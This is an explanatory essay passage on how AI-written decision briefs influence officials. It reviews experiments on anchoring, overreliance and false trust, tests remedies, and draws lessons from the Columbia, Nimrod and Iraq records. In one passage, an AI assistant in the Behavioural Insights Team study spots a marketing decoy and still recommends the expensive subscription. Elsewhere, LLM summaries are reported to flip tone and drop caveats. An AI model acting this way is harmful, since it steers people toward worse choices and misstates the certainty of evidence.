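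The argument also assumes that someone can make the challenge, but nobody can use the missing inspection memo against the brief without knowing that the memo exists. And it depends on endorsement involving more than approval, which is doubtful when people leave three-quarters of AI drafts unchanged.

How much this matters depends on the reader. A successor who wants to know whether the weight limit still makes sense can work from the justification alone. The justification is usually enough for the haulier too, if he can see the facts behind it and someone with authority will listen to his objections. A court deciding whether the county acted lawfully will also rely mainly on the stated reasons, but it needs evidence of what led to the decision if the haulier alleges bias or an improper purpose.

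An auditor can use the justification to check whether the evidence supports the decision, but not whether the engineer's review was genuine. The justification is least useful to people trying to learn from a mistake, including the engineer herself. If she kept the bridge open because she feared complaints, a better load calculation won't prevent the next error. But after reading a well-argued brief, everyone, including her, may believe that the calculation was the problem.

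## Do polished briefs anchor decision-makers, and what reduces it?

The co-writing experiments showed that an AI assistant can shift the opinions people express. A finished brief might also shift the decision itself, and psychologists can measure by how much if they know what the reader thought beforehand. They use a ratio called the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (advice − own estimate)

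In the invented bridge example, suppose the engineer first estimates that the damaged girder can wait 20 months for repair. The brief says 60 months, and after reading it she settles on 40. She has moved 20 months of the 40-month gap between her estimate and the brief's, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 that she adopted the brief's. The weight is negative if she moves away from the brief's figure, and it can't be calculated if that figure matches her first estimate.

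A high weight can be justified. If the girder really could wait 55 months, the engineer should have moved further toward that estimate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable when advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. In practice, people typically move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. But the engineer and the tool may have relied on the same inspection report. If so, the brief adds less information than it seems to, and she should give it less weight.

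### How a brief could mislead its reader

Anchoring, overreliance and unwarranted confidence often occur together, but a reader can show one without the others. If the engineer raises her estimate from 20 months to 40 because she saw the number 60, she has anchored on it, even if 40 is a good estimate. If the brief wrongly states that the crack is stable and she accepts this, she is overrelying on the brief. If her estimate stays at 20 months but the brief makes her surer of it without giving better evidence, her confidence is unwarranted.

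Fluent wording, the order of the material and omissions could each contribute to all of these.

| Feature of the brief | Anchoring | Overreliance | Unwarranted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent wording | "60 months" reads like a settled finding, so she adjusts less from it | A false claim sounds like an expert's, so she doesn't check it | She mistakes easy reading for good understanding |
| Order | The first line gives her a starting point before she reads about the crack | She reaches the caveat on page two after accepting the recommendation | Later facts seem to confirm a conclusion she has already read |
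| Omission | No competing figure pulls her the other way | Nothing in the brief suggests an error | All the facts she sees agree with each other |

### Anchoring among pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff to do a task from their own profession, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Of the 28, 25 were pathologists and more than half had over 15 years' experience. At least two weeks later, the same people repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working image-recognition model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

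The researchers then modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the person's earlier estimate and the AI's. The person's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 when participants had a ten-second countdown and 0.41 when they didn't.

The AI's advice reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. Participants moved their estimates across that threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38. So advice can reduce the average error and still cause more wrong decisions than it corrects.

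Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is those 38 cases divided by all 560 estimates that participants made with the AI. Many of these were estimates where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. The chance that someone with a correct answer abandoned it when the AI was wrong must therefore have been higher than 7%.

The study probably also overstates anchoring, because no group made both estimates without AI. Pathologists are not perfectly consistent, so some estimates near 25% would have crossed that threshold on a second look anyway. A pathologist who ignored the AI could also appear to give it some weight, because both were estimating the same quantity. However, Rosbach and colleagues found that estimates shifted towards the AI's figure even when this made them worse, though the shift was smaller when the AI's advice was poor. Some of the effect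 is therefore probably real, but 0.44 is an uncertain measure of its size.

### What a written argument adds

A brief usually gives reasons for its recommendation as well as a figure. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether more persuasive reasons have more influence. They recruited 320 people online and showed each one details of 20 individuals. Half the participants judged whether each individual earned above a certain income, and the other half judged whether each student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all but one group also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

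The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive version did not have this effect. Its exaggerated language may have put people off. A calm, reasonable brief may therefore influence an official more than one that is obviously trying to persuade.

Much of the increase in how often people followed the AI came on questions where it was wrong, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which should have helped them notice if the AI was unreliable, but officials seldom get feedback that quickly.

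In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose questions that participants were unlikely to be able to check. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against the answer.

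| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw an argument for the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But their figures don't support this when explanations are compared with no explanation. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept about 60 right and 54 wrong, so 47% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. People who also saw an argument for the answer would accept about 74 right and 58 wrong, so 44% would be wrong.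 The percentage is lower because the argument increased acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones.

All these groups did only slightly better than chance, and the main results include no significance tests. The experiment is still a useful warning about confidence. People rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but a different model had written that argument afterwards, so it could not show how the first model had reached its answer.

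The clearest evidence of unwarranted confidence comes from one of the studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In it, 27 students solved visual puzzles first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation. When they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their average confidence barely changed. After the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, although their accuracy was no better, at 48.8%. Marusich and colleagues, however, found no sign in their much larger sample that explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

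### When the summary changes the tone

A summary can influence its reader without making a recommendation. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The gap is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, though the university reports it as "32% more likely".

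The researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed a review's tone, for example from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, is a better guide to how common such changes are. Four mostly small models changed the tone of about 22% of the texts they summarised, but only 1.4% to 2.2% of the product reviews went from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral. The purchase experiment therefore shows how a badly distorted summary can affect a low-stakes choice, but a typical summary would probably have a smaller effect.

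Alessa and colleagues also measured how the order of information in a source affects its summary, by comparing the summary with each third of the text. In about 6% of cases, the summary was noticeably more similar to the opening third than to the middle. A summary could underplay a crack that an inspection report mentions only on its last page. The models tested are old or small by current standards, so the rates may not apply to the tools officials use now, but a county could run the same test on its own briefs.

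### When AI explanations help

Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from AI explanations on a different kind of task. They recruited 80 university students, who each answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%.

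The explanations helped students accept good advice and reject bad advice. Students with explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 62.5% for students without them. When the AI was wrong, students with explanations still answered correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without. About two-thirds of the improvement in overall accuracy came from accepting correct answers, and the rest from overcoming wrong ones. Students given explanations written by human experts did worse than those given the AI's explanations, answering 55.5% correctly.

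Students who had explanations did better than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. People working with AI often don't outperform it. This result contradicts any general claim that fluent explanations only persuade.

Each group had only 20 students, and nobody answered the LSAT questions without AI, so the study measures improvement over seeing the AI's answer alone, not over unaided judgement. Even with explanations, the students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The paper reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, and at least one of them is probably a copying mistake. The improvement in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence on recovery is weaker.

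In the same researchers' comparison of 100 people on visual puzzles, AI explanations did not improve accuracy significantly more than bare answers or other aids did. People who worked alone got 24.6% right, and those with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal argument better than a visual pattern, because readers have to translate a description of the pattern back into shapes. The studies also used different models and explanations of different quality, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

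Another likely difference is how much the reader can check. An LSAT question contains every fact needed to answer it, so when an explanation points out a flaw in an argument, the student can reread the argument and check. The entrance exam problems required knowledge that most participants lacked. In the income and school tasks, even a perfect argument couldn't settle the answer, because people with similar details can have different incomes or school results.

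An AI-written brief combines these situations. The engineer in the invented example can check a calculation if it includes all its inputs. A clear explanation might help her find a mistake there, but the explanation won't reveal the missing inspection memo.

### Writing down a view before reading

The simplest remedy is to make people form a judgement before they see the AI's. Researchers call this and similar methods cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One asked people to decide first and then let them change their answer, another made them wait for the AI's advice, and the third showed the advice only if they asked for it. Together, the three reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately.

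People gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. Those versions also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. If an organisation lets staff choose, they may therefore turn the remedy off, and the staff who need it most may benefit least.

A first judgement can also become an anchor. In the staged puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, people who were least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's conflicting answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. Confidence isn't a reliable sign that the AI is wrong, so people who resist its wrong answers may also reject its correct ones. An engineer who has written "20 months" may defend that figure against a brief with better evidence.

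The evidence for delay alone is less direct. Rosbach and colleagues found that people relied more on AI under a countdown, which suggests that allowing more time might help. But they also cite research in which people relied less on automation when time was short, so more time may not reduce overreliance in every task. Waiting only helps if people use the time to examine the evidence.

### Changing what the reader sees

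An organisation could also ask the tool to present evidence without a verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to use an AI's fact-checks or do more research. They could open the two documents behind each fact-check, and they overwhelmingly called this evidence the most useful information. They used it less often when the AI also wrote an explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate.

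Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would have done without it. Every group also got a verdict from the AI. In a small pilot, the researchers noticed that some people read the documents and ignored the AI, so they changed the task and added a time limit to make participants engage with it. This is weak evidence that people with the documents open and enough time may not need much protection from the AI's verdict.

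Many people won't follow a link to the evidence. Warren and colleagues describe another experiment in which answers with sources were associated with lower overreliance, although people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suspect that good sources made the answers more credible regardless of what the sources contained. Removing the verdict from briefs would also save officials less time, and the tool would still select which evidence to show.

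An opposing brief makes the case against the recommendation. The closest test is an experiment by Palod and colleagues in which one group saw arguments for and against each answer. That group accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% in the group that saw only the answer, and it also accepted more of the right ones. This is encouraging, but with 25 people in each group, the gap in wrong answers is only about seven judgements out of 100.

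Arguing both sides may not help people who already know the subject. On problems that participants said they could solve immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged 80.0% of answers correctly, compared with 61.5% for those who saw both sides. These subgroups are small, so the difference may be chance. If it is real, a plausible reason is that a fluent argument against a correct answer can make experts doubt what they know. Another problem in real briefs is that a model writing both cases from the same retrieved documents will omit the same facts from both. An opposing brief for the invented bridge would be more useful if the tool first ran new searches for evidence in favour of closure.

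In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, tested whether an AI that asks questions can help people think more clearly. In August 2025, BIT gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of short decisions. One group had no AI, a second could click to ask an AI for help, a third received the AI's help by default, and a fourth had an AI that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

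In the anchoring task, participants estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day. They first said whether the number was above or below a figure, either 100 or 50,000, that they were told was random. Without AI, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher among people who saw the higher figure than among those who saw the lower one. When the AI helped by default, the gap shrank to about 2,000. Reflective questions had no statistically significant effect on the gap.

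The AI's success here gives little reason to expect that it would keep people from anchoring on its own advice. Among people who had seen the number 100, the AI's help raised the median answer by about 8,200, to near the true figure of 9,900. They had probably replaced a random anchor with a good estimate from the AI. A bad estimate could have spread error in the same way.

This went wrong in another of BIT's questions, where participants chose between a cheap and an expensive magazine subscription. Some also saw a decoy, which cost the same as the expensive subscription but was clearly worse. Marketers use decoys to make the expensive option look better. The decoy reduced the share of people choosing the cheap subscription by 10 percentage points without AI and by 30 points with the AI's default help. When BIT tested the AI, it sometimes correctly identified the trick and then recommended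 the expensive subscription anyway.

The reflective AI made answers to two related moral dilemmas more consistent, but BIT found no lasting benefit when it later removed the AI and gave people similar decisions about money already spent and decoy options. The extra effort also made more people quit. In the group without AI, 94% of participants finished, compared with 70% of those who received help by default and 65% of those with the reflective AI. BIT acknowledges that this uneven dropout could greatly weaken or even reverse some of its results. An official who has to use a similar AI at work can't quit as the participants did, but she may click through its questions without thinking about them.

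Showing people the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. On the LSAT questions, students who saw the AI's probability for each answer got 47.0% right, about the same as those who saw only its choice. The AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities were little help. On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, while those who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2%. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that information about uncertainty can improve decisions. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which confidence scores adjusted people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. A figure such as "70% confident" is useful in a brief only if the tool has been right about 70% of the time when it gave that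 figure.

Telling the model to be neutral is easy but may not work. Alessa and colleagues instructed one model to avoid bias and cover the whole text. The model then changed the tone of product reviews slightly more often than before, and the share of summaries that leaned towards the opening of the text rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. On news interviews, the same instruction reduced changes of tone by only about one percentage point. A county that adds "be balanced" to its prompt should compare the resulting briefs with their sources before relying on the instruction.

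### Having to justify the choice

Many organisations rely on a duty to give reasons. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of experiments, the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock concluded that such a duty improves thinking only under particular conditions. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how the decision was reached than about a particular result. It also helps if the decision-maker doesn't know the audience's views.

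If a decision-maker knows what the people she answers to want, agreeing with them is easier than working out the answer. If she has to explain a choice she has already made, she may put her effort into defending it. In the invented bridge example, a box marked "reasons" that appears after the engineer clicks "approve" comes too late to affect her choice. If her director has made it clear that he wants the bridge open, even an early request for reasons may only encourage her to find the ones he will like.

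These experiments predate tools that can write a justification in seconds, so they can't show whether an engineer who expects questions about her reasoning is more likely to study the inspection report more closely or to ask the tool for a stronger paragraph. Before opening the brief, she could talk to an informed colleague who hasn't revealed his own view. That would meet more of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions than filling in a text box, but it would take up two people's time.

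### Would senior officials respond the same way?

None of these experiments tested senior officials reading briefs of several pages. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and they usually had minutes or seconds to make a low-stakes decision. An official may have days, advisers who disagree with each other, and a career to protect. She may also know which of her staff's claims to distrust. All of this could reduce a brief's influence.

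The pathologists are the closest comparison, and the more experienced ones relied on the AI less. Each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, was associated with a drop of 0.06 in reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1. That drop is modest, and the group still gave the AI considerable weight. The pathologists could also see the tissue for themselves. An official deciding about a bridge probably won't see the crack, and may be senior without knowing much about girders. On a technical question, a transport minister may be closer to the students than to the pathologists.

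Alessa suggested in the UC San Diego article that summaries could have a much more extreme influence when the stakes are high, but the experiment didn't test this. Higher stakes might equally make people check more carefully. They can also increase time pressure, and being short of time is one of the main reasons officials ask for briefs.

Officials will probably show these effects in the same direction, especially when they are hurried and can't check the evidence themselves. But the sizes of the effects may differ, so an organisation can't assume that its own staff will give an AI's figure a weight of 0.44 or accept half of its errors. Among the remedies, asking for an initial view has better support than reflective questions, but its benefit to an experienced official with a 20-page file is still unknown.

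### Why a prior judgement on file matters

An organisation can measure these effects among its own staff if staff record their view before reading the brief. It can't measure them from interviews like those in the Home Office pilot, or from a file that contains only the brief and the decision.

It would help a lot if she wrote "20 months, fairly unsure" before opening the brief and "40 months" afterwards. An outsider could then calculate how much weight she gave the brief. A choice between closing the bridge and keeping it open gives no ratio to calculate, but the first note would still show whether she had changed her mind. It would also distinguish the two invented timelines in which the request, the brief and the approval were identical, provided she was candid about having already decided to keep the bridge open.

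A single weight can't show whether the change was a good one. The brief may have contained a strain reading she hadn't seen, in which case moving towards 60 months would be learning rather than anchoring. If she also recorded which fact changed her mind, a later reader could check whether it was in the brief and supported the change, although her explanation might still be mistaken.

The measurements are more informative across many decisions. If the county's engineers recorded estimates for 50 bridges and their average weight was 0.95, the county would know that the engineers were mostly adopting the briefs' estimates. It could then compare the weights when the brief proved right with the weights when it proved wrong. Engineers who move towards good briefs and resist bad ones are using the tool well, even if their average weight is high. If they move equally far towards both, their review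 gives little protection against bad briefs.

Staff could easily defeat the measurement by reading the brief first and entering its figure as their own, or by writing something too vague to compare. The tool's log can help with the first problem if it records when each person opened the brief. To avoid vague answers, the form has to ask for a number or a definite choice, and for a few words on what the person would expect to see if that judgement were wrong.

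## What have organisations learned from recording high-stakes decisions?

A form that asks for an estimate before the brief adds to the paperwork, which people often complete without thinking. Accident inquiries, reviews of government decisions and studies of workplace records describe how this happens. Nearly all of them predate language models, so they help distinguish the problems that would exist without a drafting tool from those it would add. They mostly concern failures, so they can't show how often an equally poor record accompanied a good decision. The investigators also knew the outcome before they read the files.

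### The slide about Columbia's wing

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Just over a minute later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out whether the damage was dangerous, and presented their findings on PowerPoint slides from Boeing. NASA's managers decided the flight was safe. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts.

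The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints one of the slides with comments by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. The slide's title begins "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism". A busy manager would probably take this to mean the damage estimate was cautious, but it referred to the choice of test models. The slide divides 11 short sentences among six levels of headings and bullets. It uses "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that range from barely detectable to enough damage to kill everyone on board.

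The most important fact, at the bottom of the slide, is that the engineers' damage model relied on tests with 3 cubic inches of foam, while they estimated that the piece that hit Columbia measured 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as much. Later analysis reduced this to 400 times, still far outside the tested range. Tufte suggested that an accurate title would have called the models irrelevant.

More information disappeared at the next stage. The team's briefing took 40 minutes, even after cuts to fit the schedule. The Mission Management Team, which made the decisions during the flight, heard a three-minute version. Engineers at two NASA centres had also emailed their worries to colleagues, but none of these emails reached the management team.

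The investigators, by contrast, had the emails, tapes of the management meetings and the Mission Control log. According to an account published by Spaceflight Now, the log included details of the strike and records of telephone conversations. The investigators could use these sources to reconstruct who knew what, and when. NASA's files therefore came close to a usable record, but the people making the decision hadn't seen the most important parts of it.

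The slide was one of several failures. The tapes show the leader of the management meetings hurrying towards a conclusion she had already reached. Managers had also refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed. The slide was about the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the foam had broken a panel on the wing's front edge. A full technical report might not have saved the crew, but it would have given a reader a better chance of noticing how little the tests could show.

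The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also described how a weak argument gained authority through repetition. A few months before Columbia's final flight, foam had hit a booster rocket on another shuttle flight. At the review before the next launch, managers justified going ahead by restating earlier assessments of foam loss. They didn't discuss the strike in the review before Columbia's flight. After foam hit Columbia, the head of the management team looked up the argument for the earlier launch and called it "lousy" in an email. A tool that drafts briefs from old files could easily find that argument in several documents, and a reader might mistake the copies for independent support.

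NASA's formal risk records were too large to be much help. One list tracked 5,396 hazards. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the most serious, in which a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, because it couldn't redesign or replace the part. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A separate database of problems left out foam strikes that nobody had formally declared to be anomalies, so anyone who searched it would have underestimated how often foam came off.

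NASA engineers who think a decision is wrong can now formally ask for their dissent to be recorded and for higher management to rule on it, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* adds that, where appropriate, the concern goes into a memorandum that a representative of each side approves. This makes it harder for a manager to weaken an objection by summarising it in his own words. The agency renamed the procedure Formal Dissent in 2020, and a dissent can go as high as NASA's Administrator (NASA, 2023). But someone has to invoke the procedure, and the engineers who worried about Columbia kept their concerns among colleagues.

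NASA still relied on slides after the accident. In August 2005, seven of the 26 members of a group that checked NASA's preparations for returning to flight published their own criticisms. They blamed poor leadership for persistent cultural problems and declining engineering rigour (Harwood, 2005, *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*). In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) observed that the reasons for decisions were often still recorded only in PowerPoint charts and emails. They also warned that assessing the board's recommendations one at a time could make NASA's progress look better than it was.

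### The safety case that nobody read properly

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a compartment the crew couldn't reach.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote it between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave later led the inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented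 the loss.

The documents contained a warning. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable".

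An outsider would have seen three organisations involved and a set of approvals, and could reasonably have assumed that several experts had examined the risk. Haddon-Cave found that people instead assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. The PCAOB's warning in AS 1215 that initials alone shouldn't be taken as proof that an auditor did the work also applies to these approvals.

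People who worked on the aircraft could have corrected some of the errors. The safety case described a fire detection and suppression system in a compartment that had neither. It also assumed crews used the hot pipe only to start the engines, when they routinely used it throughout the flight. But the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

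In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants wrote at great length, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted. Auditors then checked the process rather than the substance. He noted that Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, so publishing a lesson hadn't been enough for other organisations to learn it.

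Still, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He called them invaluable if people used them as an aid to thinking, and recommended short documents written inside the organisation with the help of the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because people who set out to show that something is safe tend to look for reasons why it is. The engineer in the invented bridge example makes the same mistake by asking for a weight limit that would let the bridge stay open.

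The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014). It rejected the other four, including the new name for safety cases. The review also led to the creation of the authority itself, a regulator with about 250 staff that began work in April 2010 (Atherton, 2014). The Nimrod case influenced civilian industry too. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, has an appendix on what went wrong. These changes to rules and institutions are real, but they don't show whether people now read safety cases more critically.

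### Missing caveats and missing minutes

In both accidents, someone could have checked the crucial claim against a physical object. Intelligence assessments are harder to check, so their caveats matter more. Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) examined how the British government used secret intelligence before the invasion of Iraq.

In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who assess intelligence for ministers, described its intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". In September the government published a dossier based on the committee's work. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The Butler Review concluded that the dossier had made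 the intelligence seem fuller and firmer than it was, and that leaving out the warnings about its limits was a serious weakness.

The dossier claimed that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes. It didn't explain that the intelligence was thought to concern battlefield weapons, and many readers imagined missiles. Butler's committee found no evidence of deliberate distortion. Caveats can disappear even when nobody means to mislead, because each person who rewrites a text for a less expert reader has a good reason to simplify it. The drafting experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that a language model may remove caveats too, since its versions made hesitant writers sound much more certain.

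Butler could describe exactly what the dossier had left out because the committee's original assessments still existed. He had less evidence of how ministers had discussed them. The Cabinet discussed Iraq 24 times in the year before the war. Officials wrote good papers, but ministers outside a small group didn't receive them in advance and relied on what colleagues told them in the meetings. Butler thought this informality made it harder for the Cabinet to reach an informed collective judgement.

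The *Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016), by a committee under Sir John Chilcot, examined the paperwork in much more detail. It found that Blair and a few senior ministers and officials had made most of the decisions before the war in small meetings, only some of which had minutes. It noted that under the Cabinet Secretariat's own guidance, minutes should record both a conclusion and the reasons for it.

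The clearest gap concerned the legal case for war. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, had advised that the invasion would be lawful if Iraq had committed further breaches of its obligations to the United Nations. On 14 March 2003 his office asked Blair's office to confirm that Blair believed it had. Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view". Chilcot's committee could not establish what specific grounds Blair had relied on.

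The file therefore shows who decided, what he decided and when, but not why. The committee spent seven years on its inquiry, had access to government papers and could question Blair in person, yet it still could not establish why. A county that hopes to ask its invented engineer about a bridge eighteen months from now has much weaker means of finding out.

The government made some changes after each report. In July 2004 Blair told Parliament that small groups of this kind would meet as formal cabinet committees. The government also appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis. After the Iraq Inquiry, the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation*, a handbook with a checklist for planning military operations and advice on challenging a prevailing view. A checklist can prompt officials to consider the legal basis for an operation, but they still have to record their answer.

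### Why engineers stopped recording their reasons

Decades ago, software designers tried recording the reasons for their decisions as they worked. They called these reasons design rationale. Many used a method that the design theorist Horst Rittel had developed around 1970. It divides a discussion into issues (questions to settle), positions (possible answers), and arguments for or against each position. In *gIBIS* (1988), Conklin and Begeman described a program that displayed these elements as a network on a computer screen.

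For the invented bridge, the issue might be what to do about the crack, and the positions might be closure, a weight limit or weekly measurements. A colleague could attach the inspection memo to the weight limit as an argument against it. Unlike most ordinary files, this record would let an outsider see, eighteen months later, which options people had considered, the arguments for each and which objections nobody had answered.

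The method sometimes worked. Conklin and Burgess Yakemovic reported that a software team at the computer company NCR kept such notes on a real project for many months, at first as simple indented text. When the team reviewed the notes, it found design errors it had missed. But this was one willing team working with researchers who had developed the tool, and few others adopted the practice for long.

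Jonathan Grudin, who studied why software for groups so often fails, pointed out in 1988 that some systems require extra work from people who don't benefit from it. An engineer who records her reasons loses time today, and the person who benefits may not join the project until three years later. Her manager will probably judge her by whether she finishes the design.

The categories were also a problem. In *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), Shipman and Marshall argued that people using systems like these have to label an idea before they know what it is. Someone thinking aloud may not be able to tell whether she has raised an issue or argued for a position, and stopping to decide can break her train of thought. She may also know things about the design that she can't easily put into words. In a 1994 review, Buckingham Shum and Hammond found that sorting ideas this way took considerable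 effort, but they found much less evidence that later designers benefited.

Language models could remove most of that effort. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five models 100 real decisions from online developer forums, asked for the reasons behind each one, and compared the answers with reasons given by human experts. The models found between 63% and 72% of the experts' reasons, depending on the prompt, but only about 27% of the reasons they produced matched any the experts had given.

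The researchers judged 64% to 69% of the unmatched arguments helpful and only 2% to 3% potentially misleading. This is encouraging for someone still choosing a design. But when someone wants to know why a team chose a design last year, a good argument that the team never considered does more harm than an obviously silly one, because it looks just like a real reason.

A model is more reliable when it sorts what people said. It could take the transcript of a meeting, list the options and objections, and link each one to the speaker's words. Participants wouldn't have to interrupt their discussion to choose a category, and they could correct the list afterwards. The errors that social workers found in AI transcripts are a reason to keep the recording or transcript, at least until someone has checked the list against it. This method can only capture reasons that people express. If the engineer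 at the invented county is worried about complaints from hauliers but doesn't say so, the list will omit that reason.

When records take less work to produce, people may also think less about the decisions they record. The NCR team found its errors by working through its own notes, and Haddon-Cave valued safety cases mainly because they could make people think. If a model writes the analysis and an engineer approves it in a minute, the organisation gets a document that no one there has thought through.

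### When the file is mostly copies

Hospitals had the opposite problem, because electronic records made it very easy to write more. A doctor who updates a patient's notes can copy yesterday's entry, change a few lines and sign it. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) used a computer to search about 104 million notes for text that repeated earlier notes on the same patient. The notes covered nearly 2 million patients and were written between 2015 and 2020 in one American health system.

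Duplicates made up 50.1% of the words, and their share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Of the copied text, 45.9% came from a different author. A doctor's signature on a note was therefore poor evidence that she had written the text, or even observed what it described.

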